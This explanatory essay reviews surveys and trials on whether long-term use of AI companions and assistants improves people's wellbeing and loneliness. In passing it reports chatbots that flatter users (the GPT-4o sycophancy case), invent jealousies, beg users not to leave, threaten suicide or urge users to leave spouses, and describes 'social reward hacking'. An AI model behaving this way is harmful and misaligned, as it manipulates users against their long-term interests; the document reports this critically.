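# How to measure whether a long-term relationship with an AI system does people good

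## Long-term relationships with AI systems and how products are judged today

A person has a long-term relationship with an AI system when they return to the same chatbot for months or years for company, emotional support or personal advice. The chatbot may be an AI companion, such as Replika, Character.AI or Talkie, which people use mainly for company, friendship or romance. It may also be a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people use mostly for tasks and information but also for advice and support. Whether such a relationship leaves a person better off is an empirical question, but companies cannot answer it with their most readily available data, which show how often people come back and how much they like the replies.

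Two invented users illustrate how the gains and harms of long-term use can differ. A nurse who lives alone opens a companion app most nights after his shift. He has given the character a name and tells it about his patients, his divorce and his sister. An accountant uses an AI assistant at work for spreadsheets and letters. Over the past year she has also asked it whether to accept a promotion and how to answer her husband after an argument, but she would dismiss the idea that she has a relationship with it. The nurse's gains and harms lie mostly in how he feels and whom else he talks to, while the accountant's lie in what she decides and how her decisions turn out.

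Both have real counterparts. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, one respondent wrote that when "exhausted from the day's toil, it is a comforting companion". The accountant resembles the people in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic. It found that in about 6% of a large sample of conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 26% concerned careers and 12% relationships.

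### How many people use AI this way

Published estimates range from 4% to a third of adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. The Elon survey screened about 4,000 US internet users that May. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults who were about to start a month-long trial of talking to a chatbot. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Gault (2026) reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

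| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults entering a trial | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
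| Gallup, via Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gallup, via Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Has asked AI for advice | 68% |

Much of the spread comes from wording. The most common of the seven uses in the Elon survey was "to amuse or entertain themselves", at 66% of the group. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 38% had asked for advice on personal matters. Those shares equal about 5% and 10% of all adults online, close to Pew's 4% and 10%, so the two surveys largely agree even though they seem to differ several times over. Elon University's press summary, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions", which is a stronger claim than the screening question can support.

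Estimates also depend on whether they cover all adults or only those who use chatbots. Since 51% of US adults use no chatbot, Pew's 10% and 4% become 20% and 8% among chatbot users. How often people use AI for support makes a larger difference. Of the UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues questioned, 33% had used AI for company or support in the past year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly figure is more useful for a study of long-term relationships. It may still be too high, because although the sample matched the census, people who volunteer for a month of chatbot conversations are probably keener on chatbots than others are. Sampling younger people also raises estimates, which partly explains Gallup's figures. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared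 with 20% of those under 30.

Estimates also depend on whether a survey covers companion apps or all chatbots. Only 3% of US adults use Character.ai. Kirk and colleagues found that 5% had used a product made for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose one. A study of companion apps alone would miss most of the people who go to AI for company.

Company logs give much lower numbers because they count messages or conversations rather than people. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* cites a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT traffic that put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%. In an earlier study of its own logs, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional or personal, and under 0.5% as companionship or role-play. A small share of messages can still come from a large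 share of people, and 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is nearly 50 million, so such figures don't prove that the phenomenon is marginal, though commentators sometimes treat them as proof. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Only a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes, yet relationships and personal reflection made up just 3.2% of the conversations collected.

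In the United States in 2026, probably about one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and about one in twenty-five uses them for company.

### What makes a relationship long-term

A long-term relationship with an AI system requires more than duration, since a person can use a calculator for a decade without forming a relationship with it. Memory, repeated disclosure and habit distinguish a relationship from long use. Many people already meet the duration criterion. In the Elon survey, 48% of the group said their relationship with AI had lasted one to two years, and 17% said three years or more.

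Many chatbots have a memory feature that stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model receives, so the nurse does not have to explain again who his sister is. Users also add to this memory themselves. In the Elon group, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had named it. Disclosure builds on memory. In the same survey, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent said that "revealing more about oneself leads to deeper and more meaningful conversations". People who have confided more in one product lose more by switching to another.

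Usage data show people forming a habit. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. They had also doubled the number of different tasks they had tried, so some of the growth probably comes from practical work, such as spreadsheets, rather than personal conversations. Even so, someone who opens a tool many times a day has it close at hand when a personal question comes up.

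A first conversation has none of this, so a good one is weak evidence that the relationship will do someone good over a year. Kirk and colleagues found that the early appeal of a friendly chatbot can fade. Other effects build up too slowly to notice in one evening. The nurse may feel calmer after every chat but have stopped ringing a friend by spring, a loss that wouldn't appear in any transcript. The accountant may receive twenty replies that each sound sensible given her side of the story, but whether they helped will be clear only from the state of the marriage a year later. Judging single conversations can also undervalue a good reply. Suggesting that the nurse call his sister might irritate him and still be the most useful reply he gets all month.

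### How companies judge their products

The most common measure is engagement, or how much people use a product, such as time spent, messages sent, return visits or subscriptions kept. MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye, gave investors figures of this kind when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. In the first nine months of 2025 the app averaged 20 million monthly active users, up from 2.9 million in 2023, and 1.39 million people paid for something in it. MiniMax counts any device that performed at least one action in the app during the month as an active user. The app's revenue for the period was $18.8 million, of which $11.2 million came from advertising. MiniMax records advertising revenue when a user views or clicks an advertisement, so time in the app turns into income fairly directly.

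Makers of AI assistants publish similar numbers. OpenAI's post on adoption reports messages, tasks and regions, and describes them as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". The step from use to benefit is an assumption. OpenAI's regularly updated public dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, but it doesn't measure how users fare afterwards.

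Engagement is some evidence that a product is useful, since people tend to abandon products that are no use to them. But the nurse's nightly hour looks the same in the data whether it steadies him or keeps him from sleep. If the accountant patches things up with her husband and stops asking about him, her success shows up as a drop in engagement. Monthly totals also do not show whether relationships last, because a steady total can hide a stream of newcomers replacing people who leave. By September 2025, people had activated Talkie and Xingye on 147 million devices, about seven for every one active in an average month.

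The other measure is the rating of single responses. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, or users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these ratings to compare models and to train them, which is called preference training. People usually give the ratings right after reading the responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the general procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether users like a response, as well as its correctness, helpfulness and safety.

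Before release, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed test sets and has experienced staff talk to it. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing them with users of the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that choosing updates this way favours models that keep people coming back, even if no one intends to build one.

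Ratings capture whether an answer was clear, correct or kind, which engagement misses, but they cannot capture what happens afterwards. The accountant can judge at once whether a reply about her husband is well put, but she cannot yet know whether acting on it would be wise. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model did well on the test sets and with trial users, but three days after release the company began withdrawing it for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users' views and actions regardless of merit.

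Companies also use AI models to grade large numbers of transcripts, as Anthropic did to study its guidance conversations. This gives a better view of what the chatbot said, but it covers nothing outside the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

### The research terms

Asking users directly does not settle the matter either. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how chatbots affect their happiness, and 74% said chatbots neither help nor hurt. When asked about their relationships with other people, 72% said the same, while 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. Most of these people use chatbots for search and work, but even a heavy user has to guess how the past year would have gone without them. Comparing users with non-users has a different problem. Gallup found more loneliness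 among young people who use AI as a friend, but its researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

In a **longitudinal survey**, researchers question the same people several times, which shows what changed and in what order. Zhao and colleagues surveyed their participants five times over three weeks and once more two weeks later. Order alone does not prove cause. A divorce could lead the nurse to start using a companion app in March and make him lonelier by June, even if the app had no effect on his loneliness.

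A **randomised trial** deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, including divorces, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the treatment. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Companies already use this method in A/B tests, but those tests usually run for too short a time and don't measure an outcome in the user's life.

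An **effect size** expresses a difference in standard deviations (SDs), so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. The SD is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Suppose people rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20. After three months, the group with a companion app averages 46 and the group without it averages 50. Dividing the 4-point difference by 20 gives an effect size of 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the app group are less lonely than the average person without the app, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

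Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A **confidence interval** gives a range of values that fit the data. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. With 300 people in each group, the interval around the 0.2 in the example runs from about 0.04 to 0.36, so some benefit is likely, although it may be trivial. With 100 in each group, it runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, which fits slight harm, no effect or a moderate benefit. A trial that reports no effect may therefore have been too small to detect one.

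**Mediation** analysis is a way to test how an effect comes about. If giving up AI changes how lonely people feel, one possible reason is that they spend more time with others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by checking whether socialising one week into the trial accounted for part of the difference in loneliness at the end. Such results are weaker evidence than the main comparison because people were randomly assigned to give up AI but not to socialise more, and those who went out more may have differed in other ways that also affect loneliness.

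## Deciding what net benefit means

The net benefit of a relationship with an AI system is its gains minus its harms, relative to a stated alternative and over a stated period. To judge whether the companion app does the nurse good, researchers need to specify the alternative, the period, whose gains and harms count, and the standard for judging them. They should make these choices before collecting any data, because researchers who choose after seeing the results can usually find a combination that supports the conclusion they hoped for.

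### The comparator

Suppose that after three months of nightly conversations the nurse rates his loneliness at 46 out of 100. Nobody can observe what he would have scored without the app, but imagine we could. The scores below are invented, though their directions match those in the trials described after them.

| What the nurse does instead | Loneliness after three months | Verdict on the app |
|---|---|---|
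| Nothing | 50 | 4 points less lonely |
| Writes one line in a diary each night | 46 | No difference |
| Talks to a less warm AI | 46 | The warmth makes no difference |
| Messages a human friend each night | 40 | 6 points lonelier |

Every row describes the same app and the same nurse. An app company advertising the first row and a critic citing the last would both be telling the truth.

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the AI's measured benefit depended on what it was compared with. The researchers asked online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the AI, 7.1 with the stranger and 3.1 with YouTube, though the YouTube drop could be chance. It rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. Measured by these changes, the AI was about 12 points better than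 doing nothing, perhaps 4 better than YouTube and no better than a stranger. The groups had only 37 to 58 people, and the researchers ran the experiment in April 2023 with a model from the GPT-3 family, far weaker than today's. Few people spend their evenings sitting alone without a phone, as the do-nothing group did, so a fairer comparison leaves people to their usual habits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study of this kind, in which students given a wellness companion ended up with better wellbeing than students without the app.

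The diary and human rows are based on a trial reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Whether the chatbot did better than the journal depended on the outcome measured. It did no better on loneliness, but students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

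The best evidence comparing warmer and less warm AI is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, who varied how strongly a model invited a bond. Warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference in emotional health (0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and no detectable difference in social health. A developer can use this comparison to decide whether to make a chatbot warmer, but the nurse can't use it to decide whether to talk to one at all.

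The right comparison therefore depends on who is deciding. The nurse needs to compare the app with what he would actually do with the hour otherwise, which may be watching television. A developer choosing between two versions of a model should compare those versions. A health service with money to spend on reducing loneliness should compare the app with what else the money would buy, such as a scheme that pairs people up to text each other.

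### Opportunity cost

An hour a night comes to about 30 hours a month. Even if those hours do the nurse no harm, he gives up the value of spending them another way. So an activity can leave someone no better or worse off than before, but worse off than if they had spent the time differently.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. They randomly assigned people to talk with the AI about either emotional and personal topics or UK policy debates. After a month, the emotional group's emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than the political group's. The researchers also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once, at the start of the month. The emotional group had fared no differently from these people, while the political group had done better by 0.09 SD. The emotional group therefore seems to have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. But the differences are tiny,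 and the second comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

What a person gives up by spending time with an AI depends on the alternatives they really have. The students in Li's trial had a peer to text because the experimenters supplied one. The nurse's sister is not an alternative at one in the morning after a late shift, because she is asleep. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC News that students have many other chances to socialise, and that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

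But using the app can also change which alternatives remain. If the nurse stops ringing a friend in January, by June the friend may no longer expect to hear from him, and an evening with the app will then seem to displace nothing. Researchers who recruit him in June will underestimate what the app has displaced unless they ask how he spent his evenings before he started using it.

### The period and the users

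In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A study that ended after one conversation would have found a gap nearly three times as large.

The measurement period should also be long enough to include the end of the relationship. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on people so attached to a model OpenAI was withdrawing that they tried to recreate it. Measuring their wellbeing a month earlier would have captured the comfort the model gave them but not the effect of losing it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that designers preserve shared history across upgrades and give relationships a way to end without undue distress.

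Averages can hide users who fare badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Overall, heavier use appeared to be associated with higher wellbeing. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower wellbeing, most strongly when they used the chatbots mainly for company. The survey can't show whether the heavier use or the lower wellbeing came first, but it gives researchers good reason to decide, before they see their results, which groups they will report separately.

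### Three standards of benefit

Suppose that two years later the nurse calls the character his partner, says he is happy and has stopped looking for a human partner. Whether the relationship benefits him depends partly on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. By their standard, the relationship is good for the nurse if he feels better over the whole period than he would have without it. The lack of a human partner matters only if it makes him feel worse, now or later. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like while they believe the experiences are real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about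 more than how things feel. The objection applies less strongly to the nurse because he knows he is talking to software. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) surveyed 467 active users and found that people could form deep companionship with an AI without attributing a mind to it. Still, if the nurse wants to matter to somebody, feeling that he does may not be enough.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for another dose every morning, which the drug then satisfies. A person who took it would satisfy one more desire a day and gain nothing. Many desire theorists therefore don't simply add up satisfied wants, but give priority to wants about how one's life goes as a whole. Even those can rest on ignorance, as with an orphan raised in a monastery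 who chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside is like. Informed desire theorists therefore hold that the best life is the one a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

By this standard, the nurse's happiness isn't enough to show that the relationship benefits him. He has been married, so he knows something of what he is turning down, and if he still prefers his present life after thinking it over, the relationship does benefit him. If he always wanted children and the app made it easier to put off looking for someone, it may not. A 17-year-old whose only romance has been with a chatbot is closer to the orphan. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies a similar standard to dependence, under which acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

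Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, autonomy and perhaps competence, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. By this standard, the nurse may be missing something even though he is content, particularly if he has also lost touch with his friends. That depends partly on whether the AI relationship can itself supply friendship. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) argues that it cannot, because being a friend means caring about the other's good for its own sake, and it makes no sense to care about an AI in that way. Other philosophers defend a looser idea of friendship that would include relationships with AI. Critics often call objective lists elitist because they imply that some contented people are badly off. Some theorists respond by counting a good only if the person also enjoys or wants it, which would bring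 the verdict on the nurse closer to his own.

The choice of standard affects how to read existing results. Sahandi and Banks found that people with deeper AI companionship were much more likely to feel that their need for connection was met, but their loneliness differed only weakly from other users'. A study that measured only the first would report a stronger association than one that measured only loneliness. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not choose between the theories, on the ground that the goods they describe support one another. That is often true, and for many users all the standards will agree. In cases like the nurse's, they give different answers, so researchers need to have measured his feelings, his considered preferences and the state of his friendships separately. Researchers who record only mood are adopting the hedonist standard, even if they don't intend to.

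### Paternalism and preferences that products shape

One objection is that researchers and companies have no standing to contradict a competent adult who says an AI partner makes him happy. In *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' views on love between humans and AI, one participant warned that "too much interference could make these interactions feel unnatural". This participant was objecting to the amount of interference, since they also wanted policies to help people balance AI and real-life relationships.

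The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will do them good. Measuring how the nurse is doing, with his agreement, doesn't meet this definition. Researchers can conclude that he would be better off with more human company and still believe that nobody should make him seek it. Secretly training the chatbot to act less warmly towards him until he calls his sister would be paternalistic.

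A stronger reply is that the product may have created the user's preference. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with the warmer models, compared with the cooler ones, raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Some products put much more pressure on users. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of young adults' romantic experiences with AI companions, found chatbots that started romances unprompted, invented jealousies and begged users not to leave. One threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship. Deferring to a user's wish to stay with such a chatbot partly means deferring to the company that designed it.

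Human partners also change what people want, so an AI system's influence on a preference isn't enough reason to discount it. A more useful test is whether the person would still accept the preference after learning how it came about. For example, someone who kept using a chatbot because it pretended to cry may feel differently about staying after learning that the crying was designed to keep him subscribed.

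Two responses respect both sides. Soft paternalists would intervene only to ensure that a choice is informed and voluntary. They might show the nurse how his hours in the app have grown and ask whether that is what he wants. If he says yes, they leave him alone. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that competent users could choose in advance to let an AI override them in certain circumstances. The nurse might ask his app to refuse conversations after midnight. Because he consented, the refusal would not be paternalism under the definition above.

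### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals or values. Developers usually treat those goals as fixed before the conversation starts and treat people's feedback as evidence of whether the system has met them. Several of the researchers who ran the month-long trial also co-wrote *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a long relationship can change both the goals and the feedback. The nurse may come to want different things because of the chatbot, and he may rate its replies more generously because he has grown fond of it. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with human goals while taking into account how the person and the system influence each other.

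"Social reward hacking" occurs when a system trained to increase conversation length, disclosure or positive ratings uses social cues, such as flattery or displays of sadness, to get these results while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. This can emerge from training without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to spot than a con artist's deception.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three tensions within the user and link each to a psychological need. One is between the present self and the future self, and they link it to competence. The accountant wants a finished reply to her husband tonight, but she might handle the next argument better if the AI made her draft the reply herself. Kirk and colleagues suggest that deliberately adding some friction could protect people's abilities, and that an AI could use evidence and argument to help people change if they want that help.

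Another tension concerns autonomy, which the paper describes as making choices that are authentically one's own. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a close relationship with an AI makes its advice both more welcome and harder to resist. The paper acknowledges that legitimate changes of preference are difficult to distinguish from undue influence.

The remaining tension is between AI bonds and human ones in meeting the need for relatedness, the experience of belonging. An AI companion may meet some of this need while making human company seem like hard work, because the AI rarely requires compromise. Since loneliness often precedes strong attachment to an AI, a person could get caught in a cycle of relying on the AI more and on people less.

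The framework helps researchers decide what to look for, but not how much present comfort a future gain is worth. It also leans towards a short objective list, since it treats competence, autonomy and relatedness as universal needs. Unlike Lott and Hasselberger, it holds that the user's perception of a relationship matters most, and that whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant to the effects on the user.

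### People outside the relationship

So far, only the user's interests have counted. The accountant's husband takes no part in her conversations about him, but they affect him. If replies that take her side leave her feeling better and him worse, researchers who question only her will record a benefit. The nurse's sister may miss his calls even if he doesn't. A child may get less of a parent's attention, or more if the parent sleeps better and worries less. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues mention chatbots that have told users to leave their wives, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* raises the possibility that pushy AI partners teach young adults distorted ideas of intimacy, which would affect their later human partners.

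Companies already partly accept, in principle, that effects on people other than the user matter. Anthropic wants Claude to care about these people's wellbeing, though without representing their interests as it does the user's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* states that the company's models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. Neither principle covers how to weigh a user's gain against a partner's loss. Researchers should at least report the two separately, since a single total would hide who was harmed. The objection that intervening is paternalistic is also weaker when the aim is to protect a child or spouse rather than to protect users from themselves.

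## Measuring wellbeing and loneliness

A person's mood, loneliness and lasting wellbeing can change in different directions, so researchers need to measure each separately. Mood is how someone feels at the moment, and it can change within minutes. Loneliness is the distress of having less connection with other people than one wants. A person can feel lonely despite having a spouse and many colleagues, or spend most of their time alone without feeling lonely. Lasting wellbeing is how someone's life goes over weeks or months, including how they usually feel, how satisfied they are and whether their days seem worthwhile. An hour with a companion app could improve someone's mood without making them less lonely or happier with their life.

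### The main questionnaires

Researchers usually rely on standard questionnaires, which let them compare results across studies.

| Questionnaire | What people report | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily life | Last two weeks | 0–100, higher is better |
| PHQ-9 | How often nine symptoms of depression bothered them | Last two weeks | 0–27, higher is worse |
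| GAD-7 | How often seven symptoms of anxiety bothered them | Last two weeks | 0–21, higher is worse |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, full version | How often they have each of 20 feelings about their contact with others | In general | 20–80, higher is lonelier |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short version | How often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated | In general | 3–9, higher is lonelier |
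| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | How far they agree with 54 statements about their life | Mostly in general | 18 separate scores from 1 to 5 |

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) screens for depression, and the GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) screens for anxiety. People rate each symptom from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", and clinicians usually investigate further if the total is 10 or more. Healthy people score close to zero, so their scores have little room to improve. A trial with few depressed participants may therefore find no change on the PHQ-9 even if an app has made their lives better. One of the PHQ-9's nine questions covers thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers who use it need a plan for responding to worrying answers.

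The UCLA scale has several versions, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the registered plan for a French trial described below, uses the short version, which has three questions, and adds up the answers, each scored from 1 to 3. Other researchers score the same three questions on a 100-point scale. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who would be embarrassed to apply it to themselves. The French team also asked about loneliness directly.

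The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is the broadest of these questionnaires, with 54 statements about relationships, engagement, mastery, autonomy, meaning, optimism and feelings. Its separate scores can show that someone has gained in one area and lost in another. That makes it the best match for an objective list theory of wellbeing. But it is long to answer every month, so researchers might use it at the start and end of a study and a shorter questionnaire in between.

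### Scoring a WHO-5 questionnaire

Suppose the nurse fills in the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-item wellbeing index, before he installs the app and again three months later. He rates how often each statement was true over the past two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). A 2 means less than half of the time and a 3 means more than half.

| Statement | Before | After three months |
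|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and in good spirits | 2 | 3 |
| Calm and relaxed | 1 | 3 |
| Active and vigorous | 3 | 3 |
| Woke up fresh and rested | 1 | 1 |
| Interesting daily life | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |
| Total × 4 | 40 | 52 |

WHO (2024) suggests a cut-off of 50. A lower score indicates poor wellbeing and is a reason to check for a condition such as depression, though it isn't a diagnosis. The nurse's score has risen from below the cut-off to just above it.

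He has also gained 12 points. TAO Connect's *WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, a scoring guide from a provider of online mental-health tools, treats a change of 10 points or more as clinically significant. Each step on an answer is worth 4 points, so a person's answers have to change by at least three steps in total. If the late conversations had kept the nurse from sleeping well and he had answered 0 for feeling rested, his score would have been 48, still below the cut-off, and his gain would have been 8 points, too small to count as clinically significant.

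One answer can change the result, so researchers should read a single person's score cautiously. The 10-point rule also draws on research with psychiatric patients and may suit other people less well. Because the rule applies to individuals, a trial's average effect can be much smaller than 10 points and still matter if a minority of users improve or deteriorate a great deal. Researchers should therefore report both the averages and how many people's scores in each group rose or fell by at least 10 points.

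### From fifteen minutes to a week

Chatting with an AI companion can make people feel less lonely straight afterwards. The best evidence comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In the largest, 1,381 adults spent 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 chatbots: a caring companion, an assistant that gave help without emotion, or a limited chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot. The companion's advantage over the limited chatbot was 0.50 standard deviations.

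People also felt more heard by the companion, which they rated 71 out of 100, than by the assistant, which they rated 25. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's performance did. But the researchers took these measurements at the same moment, so people who had simply enjoyed the chat may have given favorable answers to every question.

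Asking people about loneliness before a chat could affect their answers afterwards by drawing attention to the subject. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 26 among companion users and 37 among users of the limited chatbot, so the effect does not depend on asking twice.

A week-long experiment gives little sign that the relief lasts until the next day. One group talked to a companion with a memory feature for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only answered the loneliness questions. Across the week, the companion group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. If the relief had carried over to the next day, the companion group should have begun each chat less lonely than the control group. But the control group scored 37 on the second day and 33 on the fifth,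 close to the companion group's average before chatting.

Loneliness also fell over the week, but it fell at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves supportive. In their 2024 working paper, they wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the 2026 published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they describe the same result as "momentary reductions", which fits the data better.

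### From two to six weeks

Li's two-week trial distinguishes mood from loneliness most clearly. Students texted a chatbot, texted a fellow student or kept a diary. They completed a UCLA loneliness scale at the start and on day 15, and reported their mood daily. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% among both the chatbot users and the diary writers. Students were in a better mood after chatbot conversations, but they did not become any less lonely than the diary writers.

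Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day and that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth from the chatbot doesn't explain the result. The students, though, expressed far less empathy to the chatbot than to each other. Li told UBC News that giving support as well as receiving it makes people feel they matter, and that this may be what AI companions lack. The trial did not test that explanation, because it did not randomly assign students to give more or less support.

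Two features of the trial favoured the human partners. The pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that today's systems far surpass. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, and lonelier people may respond differently. PsyPost describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students in which regular conversations with Replika that followed a detailed plan eased loneliness.

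In a much larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants, all French adults, to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and felt more depressed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that this group nevertheless rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. Someone judging the tools by those ratings alone would have wrongly concluded that they improved wellbeing.

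The researchers had calculated in advance that even if only 8,000 people completed the trial, they would probably detect a difference of 0.06 SD. A harm can therefore be statistically clear here and still be slight for most people. Participants discussed personal matters because the researchers had asked them to, whether or not they had anything they wanted to discuss. The result is strong evidence against recommending daily personal conversations with AI to the general public as a cure for loneliness. It is weaker evidence about the nurse, who chose his app and may get something from it that a reluctant participant would not.

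Kirk and colleagues found that making a chatbot warmer had no effect on emotional health after four weeks. Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

### A purpose-built wellbeing app

A chatbot designed to improve people's lives outside the chat may do better than a general one. Flourish is a mobile app built around Sunnie, a chatbot that asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week, and surveyed everyone at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

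| Outcome | Result with the app, compared with the waiting list |
|---|---|
| Positive mood | Higher, by 0.33 SD at week six |
| Loneliness | Fell in both groups, slightly faster with the app |
| Belonging and resilience | Improved |
| Mindfulness and flourishing | Held steady, while the waiting list declined |
| Closeness to the university | Possible improvement, but chance could explain it |
| Negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress | No detectable difference |
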